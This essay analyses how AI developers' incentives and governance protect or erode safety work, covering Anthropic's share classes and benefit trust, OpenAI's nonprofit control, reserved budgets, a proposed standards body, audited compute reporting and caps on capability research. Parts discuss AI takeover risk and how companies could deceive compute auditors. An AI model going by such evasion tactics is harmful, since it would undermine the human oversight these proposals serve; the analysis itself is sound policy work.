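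Buyers' behavior after the Hugging Face incident is a crude test of whether they punish a developer for unsafe conduct. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, records which AI companies its American business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% of these businesses against 32.3%. Anthropic was still ahead in July, but by late August OpenAI was growing faster, according to Сизов's *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026). Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this to a good new OpenAI model, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, and the data retention rules that he said regulators had set for Fable 5. Anthropic had told Fable users that it must keep their data for 30 days.

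A month is a short time to change suppliers, and Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies. Some may have avoided OpenAI because of the incident, but if so, the new model attracted enough others to outweigh them. Mowshowitz, too, attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter to the quality of its models in practice and to Fable's data retention.

The evidence from consumers is similar. In Zou's survey, 59% of the people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust put Claude higher, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. People who used Claude trusted it far more than people who had only heard of it, which could mean that experience builds trust or that trusting people choose Claude. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

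Developers that sell mainly to businesses seem to know what their buyers want. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Canadian company Cohere, has a section on "enterprise safety". It concentrates on whether customers can adjust the model's safety behaviour to their needs and whether the model treats demographic groups alike when it handles data about real people. Cohere also tests for some core safety behaviour in every setting.

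None of these surveys offered buyers a choice between two models with the same price and abilities but different risks to outsiders. Zou's method could easily include that choice, and the result would be better evidence about demand for safety than any of the market shares.

### What rivals copy

Even if customers don't reward a precaution, rivals may adopt it to compete for researchers. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Researchers are scarce and know more than customers do about a developer's precautions, so by choosing where to work they could reward work on long-run control that no customer would pay for. However, the only evidence that recruits have changed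 rivals' behaviour this way is Amodei's recollection.

The best documented case of copying is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which sets out the precautions its models require as they become more capable. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have since introduced bioweapons classifiers much like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and say that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

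The other companies faced the same risks and dealt with the same governments, so some might have written a framework anyway. Publishing a framework also takes few resources. The classifiers are better evidence because running them takes compute, but Anthropic doesn't name the companies that introduced them.

Other companies are less likely to copy a precaution if it is very expensive. Anthropic says that it could afford the safeguards it has introduced so far, but that some later ones might be impossible without collective action. In February 2026 it turned several of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a serious effort to match a rival's more effective precaution if the cost is comparable, which could have the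 opposite effect.

Imitation may also fail to make a rival safer, because the precaution it copies may replace one it would have paid for anyway. Suppose a rival is willing, for commercial reasons, to spend $100 million on blocking misuse, and a mission-driven developer publishes a method that saves the rival $30 million. If the rival wants only a fixed level of protection, it now spends $70 million, ends up no safer, and has $30 million more for capability research. The same can happen when a charity pays for safety work that companies were about to do.

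Accidents can produce a similar effect. Companies and governments tend to do more about safety after a visible failure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. If voluntary work prevents small accidents, people may worry less and spend less until the next accident. On this view, safety spending keeps returning to a level that depends on how alarmed people are, and doing more of the usual safety work changes that level very little. The argument holds only if the accidents are small enough to recover from, because nobody can count on learning from a failure that could be irreversible.

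The first version of this argument also assumes that the rival's target is fixed. But if another developer publishes a cheaper way to screen requests, the rival may add protection it would not have bought at the old price.

Where no company has a commercial reason to do the work, a mission-driven developer that funds it replaces little that others would have done. Examples include ambitious research on controlling far more capable models, and methods for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. Such a developer can therefore add most by paying for work its customers won't pay for, but that spending would also be the easiest to cut in a bad year.

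## The case for protecting mitigation through ownership and board control

A founder who intends to keep paying for unprofitable safety work may leave, lose control of the company, or change their mind after a few bad quarters. Some founders therefore want legal rules that bind their successors and, to some extent, themselves.

Anthropic gave its own reasons in 2023. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and directors are often paid partly in shares. A director who approves an expensive precaution to protect outsiders therefore answers only to people who lose money by it. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain with the company, but most of the public can't. Anthropic argued that the more a business affects people who can't bargain with it, the worse the default rules of company law serve them, and that AI could affect them on an unprecedented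 scale.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, cites Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example of the problem. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Gadinis thinks Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing such a high offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the site.

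But founders are shareholders too. NPR puts the stake of each of Anthropic's seven founders at more than $20 billion. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to put profit first, though people who plan to give money away may still want more to give. A structure that restrains investors but not founders protects safety spending only as long as the founders support it.

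### What public benefit status permits and compels

Public benefit status mainly permits directors to weigh other interests against shareholders' returns. If directors delay a product and the shares fall, investors can't win a lawsuit just by showing that an earlier launch would have made more money. If Twitter had had this status, its directors could have considered how a sale would affect people other than shareholders.

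The duty to balance interests requires much less. Under Delaware's statute on these companies, directors meet it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Suppose a board reads a careful memo on the risks, discusses it for an hour, and cuts the safety budget from $600 million to $300 million because sales are down. A court would probably find that the directors had met this duty.

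Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, the statute requires them to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund or a wealthy individual could easily buy. The bigger problem is that a plaintiff would have so little on which to base a claim. People who own no shares can't sue to enforce the duty even if a model harms them, although other laws may give them a claim. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that public benefit corporation status doesn't make directors accountable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust.

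The other listed companies with this status also offer little precedent for Anthropic. They are far smaller, according to Ortutay, and include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Kreps also doubts that people inside Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" would know how to measure public benefit.

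Anthropic responds to the measurement problem with an annual report. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company assesses its progress on five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust adds a commentary. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". The report gives outsiders something to criticise, but Anthropic chose the goals and graded itself on them, so the report only partly answers Kreps.

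### Who controls Anthropic

The prospectus Anthropic filed for its November 2026 listing sets out five classes of share, which separate the right to profits from the right to choose directors.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
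| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors, one of them with conditions |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few specified matters |

General votes decide shareholder proposals and elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are split.

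In a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), Anthropic justifies founder control by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control does prevent investors who dislike a costly precaution from voting out the founders' directors, but it would protect those directors just as well if the founders lost interest in safety.

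Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives their stakes from the final prospectus as 14.6% and 13.4%, all in Class N. Both can still put pressure on Anthropic through suppliers' contracts, which set the terms on which it gets financing and equipment. Zinner notes that the existence of these contractual rights is no evidence that anyone has used them that way.

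The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees choose new members after notifying the board's nominating committee, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Their single Class T share lets them elect and remove directors, but according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

Accounts of the trust's power differ because it fills three of its four board seats alone but shares control of the fourth. The trust picks a candidate for that seat, but the nominating committee can reject the choice and pass the decision to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The committee can do the same if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. Daniela Amodei already sits on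 it, which Nasdaq's rules permit because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

So the trust securely controls three of the seven seats. The fourth, which would give it a majority, also depends on a committee close to the founders or on a staff vote.

The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust. According to NPR, this takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders. If the founders' own 50.1% counted towards that majority, they could dissolve the trust alone. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Mowshowitz both describe the founders as acting together with employees to overrule the trust, which suggests that the founders' share doesn't count.

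Under the original 2023 design, as Morley and colleagues explained, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic called this a failsafe, needed because the trust was an experiment. The present rule gives every founder a veto, so investors can't get rid of the trust by themselves, but a simple majority is now enough once the founders agree.

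Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL reports that the directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended. Investors could therefore replace only some of the directors in any one year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. If someone outside the trust acquires the Class T share, the directors will still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

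### A three-month delay

Suppose that in 2027 a director chosen by the trust proposes to delay a new model by three months for extra testing. The news leaks and Anthropic's shares fall by 15%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $225 billion. Each founder loses at least $3 billion. The employees, whose combined stake NPR estimated at $232 billion, lose about $35 billion, or an average of $6.6 million each.

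The board may never need to vote on delaying a model, because under the Responsible Scaling Policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the model's risks well enough to go ahead. If they agree to wait, the model is delayed. The trustees have a direct say in one case. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The trustees could then stop the plan by withholding their approval, but this power comes from a policy that Anthropic has changed before.

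If Amodei wants to release the model, the director needs four votes on the board to delay it. The delay passes by four to three if all four of the trust's directors vote for it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule that leaves such decisions to the board. Still, a board that can replace the chief executive can usually get its way.

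Now suppose that the director in the fourth seat sides with the founders' three. The delay fails by the same margin. The trust can replace any of its other three directors, but they already voted for the delay. To remove the one who didn't, the trust must either accuse that director of misconduct or get the nominating committee's consent. If the committee refuses, employees who have just lost $35 billion decide. Gadinis refers to this difficulty when he says that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

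A vacant seat can also weaken the trust's control of the board. A director resigned from one of the trust's four seats in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. The remaining six directors could split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing. If that rule still applies, leaving the seat empty gives the deciding vote to the chief executive, whom the trust may one day need to overrule.

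Public investors have less power than one might infer from the fall in the share price. They can sell, complain, and vote at the next election for three of the seven board seats, but the founders will outvote them if the founders are united. A lawsuit over the lost $225 billion would be hard to win because the directors are free to balance profit against public benefit.

An investor who thinks the trustees are failing in their duty is in a worse position. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year and keep it throughout the case. Excluding Amazon's and Google's shares, such a holding would be worth roughly $100 billion. Nobody who first bought at the listing could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but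 an outside investor would have to persuade one of them to do so.

The founders can replace their own three directors but not the trust's. If all seven founders agree, they can ask the voting shareholders to dissolve the trust, and many shareholders might want to after a 15% fall. Tallarita expects this sort of alliance, in which the founders and employees could "neutralize" the trustees' control in a fight over whether to hold back a model. But a single founder could block the request by refusing to join it. A listed company also needs time to call a vote, so the three months might end before the result is known. The threat of dissolution probably matters more than the vote, since trustees who expect to lose may prefer not to start the fight.

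Anthropic still has bills to pay while a launch is delayed. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. At that rate, it owes nearly $18 billion every three months, whether or not the new model is on sale. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards have their finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. Otherwise, a board may discover during a dispute that it has the right to wait but can't easily afford to.

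The structure looks strong against outside investors but much weaker against united founders who have the staff's support. Its effects are hardest to predict when the founders disagree with each other, because the Class F votes then follow those of the public investors and the trust becomes almost impossible to dissolve.

Legal power may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode therefore can't show how staff would react to a delay for testing, but it does show that directors can lose control of a company after making a decision they had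 the authority to make. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a safety delay, since many of them presumably joined because of its mission, but Kreps told NPR that sudden wealth will "raise the temperature and egos" there.

### Whether the trustees would act

Some critics doubt that the trust would press for a delay. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body, and its membership supports him. The first five trustees, chosen by Anthropic's board, included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on controlling advanced AI. The four in office in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who works in global health, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke has more experience of making high-stakes decisions under pressure than almost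 anyone in AI. But none of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety, so they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

Much of that advice would come from Anthropic. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, although it can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets. Before the listing, the charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

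The press has sometimes credited the trust with more power than it has. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writes that the trust can technically override the company and stop a release, which is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, is closer to the prospectus in saying that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and therefore has little hope that the trust will act as a check on the company.

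Anthropic would reply that it never meant the trustees to make such decisions. In 2023 it said it expected the board to make the important choices and the trust to focus on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test models carefully rather than rush to be first. That is a fair answer to Gadinis and Chaudhry if the trust picks directors who share its concerns, but it doesn't address Tallarita's and Mowshowitz's concern about who can get rid of the trust.

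Dario Amodei responded to that kind of doubt on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and that "we will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He may well mean it, but the legal structure is supposed to make a promise about his own conduct unnecessary. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the founders and the trust hold the power between them, so people either trust them to balance society's interests or don't. Frazier similarly calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

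Gadinis sees one advantage in the listing. Investors will now ask Anthropic questions in public, and the company will answer some of them, both because it wants investors' confidence and because securities law requires it. For example, loops complained in early October 2026 that Anthropic had never published the trust agreement, and by the end of the month it was part of the filing.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

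OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept a 26% stake and, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. Anthropic's trust has secure control of only three board seats, so the Foundation has much stronger formal power.

OpenAI would decide on the same three-month delay through a different process. An internal group would assess the model and recommend safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates would decide whether it was safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation could then stop the release without the support of a majority of the business's directors, even if the model met OpenAI's own safety thresholds. If those directors resisted, the Foundation could replace them all.

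The conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. OpenAI's rule makes it harder to defend a risky launch on the grounds that it would make money, though directors who want to launch can still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead.

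The main weakness is that many directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, prefers the settlement to earlier plans that would have left the Foundation mostly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. So does Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined in September 2026 and can observe the other board's meetings but not vote.

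The Foundation's stake also gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Whenever OpenAI's value falls by a dollar, the Foundation loses 26 cents it could have spent on charitable work. Its directors could sincerely weigh a delay against research grants they could no longer make.

OpenAI has an enforcer that Anthropic doesn't, because state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and don't need to own shares to do so. They are probably most useful against a clear breach, such as OpenAI taking away the committee's power to stop a release. They seem less likely to challenge the committee's view of a particular model. Aprill points out that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

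Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its move away from its charitable origins. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker described the new structure as still in force.

### Control over directors and a guaranteed budget

The powers described so far determine who makes decisions, but none of them guarantees a fixed amount of money or compute. Even if the trust filled all four of its seats on Anthropic's board with sincere people, those directors could still vote to halve the budget for long-run safety research in a bad year because they thought the company's survival mattered more. They might be right, but a founder who wants the research to continue regardless needs something that takes the decision away from that year's directors.

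A company could reserve compute for safety, but it matters a great deal whether it pledges a fixed amount or a share of whatever compute it has at the time. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. If a company's stock of chips doubles every year, an amount that is 20% of it today will be 10% next year and 2.5% in three years, even if the company keeps its pledge. A share of current compute doesn't shrink, though it may grow faster than the safety staff can use it. If the staff grows by 30% a year while compute doubles, each researcher will have 3.6 times as many chips after three years. Some chips would then sit idle, or the company would use them for other work and label it safety. Reserved chips also need priority, because a tenth of the compute only when nobody else wants it is much less useful than a tenth at all times. Audits like those Lifland proposes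 could catch some of these problems, provided the auditors don't just accept the company's own labels.

A minimum in the charter would be harder to abandon than a pledge. It would also be easier for a court to enforce, since a missed percentage is much easier to prove than a failure to balance competing interests properly. Suppose the charter reserves 6% of a $10 billion research budget for safety, or $600 million. If the budget falls to $5 billion, the minimum falls to $300 million, which allows exactly the cut that the founder wanted to prevent. The rule only stops the company from cutting safety by more than it cuts everything else. A minimum in dollars would not fall in a bad year, but it could become trivial as the company grew or ruinous if it shrank. Either kind may turn into a maximum, because a finance department can refuse requests for more by pointing out that it has met its legal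 obligation. At Anthropic, the founders have a majority of the general votes, so the minimum would bind them only if changing it also required the trust's consent.

An endowment puts money beyond the company's control. If a developer gave $10 billion to an independent body that spent 4% a year, the body could fund $400 million of research annually for as long as its investment returns covered the spending, even after the developer had lost interest. The body would need to sell the developer's shares and buy other assets, because otherwise its income would drop in the years when the developer was most tempted to make cuts of its own. An endowment could pay outside researchers to work on published models, but only the developer could let them study an unreleased one or change how it is trained.

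Anthropic's new public benefit fund resembles an endowment but has a different purpose. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to shareholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic's main example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The shares may not be used for lobbying or political donations.

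Anthropic says that it keeps safety research inside the company because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund therefore doesn't guarantee any support for that research. Those who run the fund could presumably choose to give to outside safety charities, but it is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic has set the shares aside without giving up control of them. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is closer to a real endowment because the Foundation is a separate nonprofit, although it isn't bound to spend the money on safety either.

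A head of safety with a veto over releases would protect the time for mitigation more directly than the money for it. The strength of the veto depends largely on who can dismiss this person. If the chief executive can, the veto will last only until the two seriously disagree. A trust or nonprofit committee could instead appoint the head of safety for a fixed term. OpenAI's safety committee already has a similar power over releases, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would have it if the company's policy required both the officer and the chief executive to approve a release.

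A veto can also bring in money for testing. If each week of delay costs $500 million in lost sales, a product team will gladly pay $100 million to finish the tests a week sooner. The veto holder doesn't need a guaranteed budget for this work, because the people who want to launch will fund it. They have no such reason to pay for research on controlling models several generations away, because no launch depends on it. That research needs a reserved share or an endowment, and its results are also the hardest to check.

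## The case that only limits shared by rivals can protect mitigation

A reserved budget or a safety veto restrains only the company that adopts it, and rivals can take its customers while it waits. Supporters of shared limits want to remove that disadvantage. A cost that every rival bears doesn't change which company is ahead, so a precaution that would ruin one company acting alone may be affordable if they all take it.

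Suppose two rivals have 10,000 chips each and use 6,400 of them for capability research. One moves 2,000 of those chips to safety research. By the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, its capability research now runs about 15% slower, and after a year it is nearly two months behind. If both companies move 2,000 chips, both slow down by the same amount and neither falls behind. Each still waits longer for its next model and may lose some sales, but not to the other company.

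The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 applied this reasoning to countries as well as companies. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools so that slowing down would be an option, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

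OpenAI researcher Leo Gao added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is a convenient belief for people whose companies haven't stopped, and some signatories, such as Amodei, could have slowed a company down themselves. But the signatories were asking for tools that could be used against their own employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

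### Agreements among companies

Rivals could agree on limits without waiting for a law. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

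The three companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, a window that was still open in early December.

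The body would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting accidents. It would also certify auditors and turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. If every member had to pay for the same tests, none could get ahead by skipping them. But the founders had not set out any enforcement powers, and they were still debating whether the body should run tests itself. 李 adds that the founders expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments.

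FINRA can threaten brokers with expulsion because US law generally requires them to belong to it, but an AI company could leave the new safety body. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group with some of the same founders, doubted that new bodies of this kind solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry.

A second agreement includes two of the sceptics. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continued self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027.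 The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that wants to spend little could therefore hire a cheap auditor and give it a narrow job, so the accord does little to equalise rivals' costs.

Antitrust law generally forbids private agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. Rivals can agree on how to test a model with much less legal risk than on when to release one. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said safety matters more than getting an antitrust exemption first and compared the companies' work to cooperation in aviation. The comparison works well for sharing accident reports but much less well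 for agreeing to hold back new products, since aircraft makers don't jointly decide to postpone their next aircraft.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As Kitson describes it, the exemption wouldn't cover a promise among rivals to cut capability research. Companies would therefore find it hardest to agree on the most expensive kinds of mitigation without government help.

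### Disclosing and capping research compute

Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating. In the two-firm game described earlier, a firm that broke an agreement to go slowly could raise its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.54. If auditors had a one-in-six chance of catching the firm, and it got nothing when caught, cheating would no longer raise its expected payoff. Real penalties would probably be milder, so real audits would have to catch cheating more often.

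The most detailed plan for such audits is Lifland's verified compute allocation disclosure, a system of audited compute reports. He argues that almost every form of pacing depends on it. For example, a company could promise not to use its newest model for research and then run the model on chips the auditors didn't know about.

Under the reporting system Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which type of chip it used and for how many hours. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customers' requests, it would include the model and whether the conversation is later used in training. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI models and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything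 else.

The company might publish the results every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were really capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it as capability research. If the company had mislabelled only 2%, the chance of including one would be 45% for one report and 91% over four.

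Auditors have to establish that the logged chips did what the company reported and that the company isn't using any others. To look for unlogged chips, they could compare the log with purchase records, rental contracts and electricity bills. But a company could also let an outside firm do research with its publicly available model and then bring the results in-house, or do its own research with a rival's model. Lifland wants auditors to check for both.

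Once outsiders can trust companies' figures on compute use, a rule can limit how much goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15% of each company's compute. In their example, an ordinary company uses 64%. Tadepalli's formula implies that cutting this share to 15% with the same staff would slow capability research to about half its former speed.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by one year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. A cap that started later would presumably cause a shorter delay.

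A cap on research has an advantage over a rule that only delays the training of new models. Lifland warns that if researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, progress could jump as soon as training resumes, and China could steal the unused methods before then.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company might also stretch the definitions without lying outright. Dean and Larsen worry most that companies would use outside compute or label capability research as something else.

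They think extra measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that appears to be at the 15% cap could be using 21%, and its research would run about 16% faster than an honest rival's. That is a real temptation to cheat, but the advantage is far smaller than that of ignoring the cap altogether.

The definitions are harder to fix than the logs. Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability research includes work that also improves safety. Under a tight cap, this work would compete for chips with research that had no safety benefit, and a commercially minded company might cut the safety work first. The cap could then crowd out some of the most useful kinds of mitigation, even though it was meant to protect mitigation.

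The AI Futures Project has suggested a way around this. Each company would have to use, for instance, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and results it published, with limited exceptions. A company with 10,000 chips would have to use 2,500 for published safety work, compared with the 400 that go to all "other research" in the ordinary division. Auditors wouldn't need to decide whether a project was about safety, because a company that did capability research under that heading would have to give the results to its rivals. The drawback is that China would also receive them.

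### Laws that bind every competitor

A company can't opt out of a law as it can quit a standards body, and rivals can obey a law without making a deal with each other. In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development. Anthropic has already started doing some of this, including working with outside evaluators, and a law would require its competitors to do the same.

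The speed limit shows most clearly how much difference a shared rule could make. Amodei proposes that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, though Amodei has said that it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei is therefore willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if rivals have to wait too. This fits the case for shared limits well, but such a promise is easy to make while no law requires the longer wait.

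Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced this delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delays too short to matter. Still, the rise does not support the idea that investors punish every act of restraint.

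Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. He imagines that it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits come to 12 weeks. Under Amodei's proposed law, the total would be between 12 and 18 months. It would be four and a half years under one option from the AI Futures Project, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training. All these totals overstate the delay, because a company can keep using its older models while it waits.

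As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main AI proposals before it, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, so a reckless company couldn't win customers by releasing a model its careful rivals would hold back. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would delay them all by a similar amount. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, comes closest to a common speed limit because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave companies freer than the other two bills would to differ in how careful they are.

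The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Each company could then decide how to stay below the limit, perhaps by choosing a training method that was safer but ten times less efficient. That choice would ruin the company if its rivals could use the faster method. But someone has to estimate the risk, and two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by more than the limit itself. An incompetent or hostile government could also abuse such a flexible rule.

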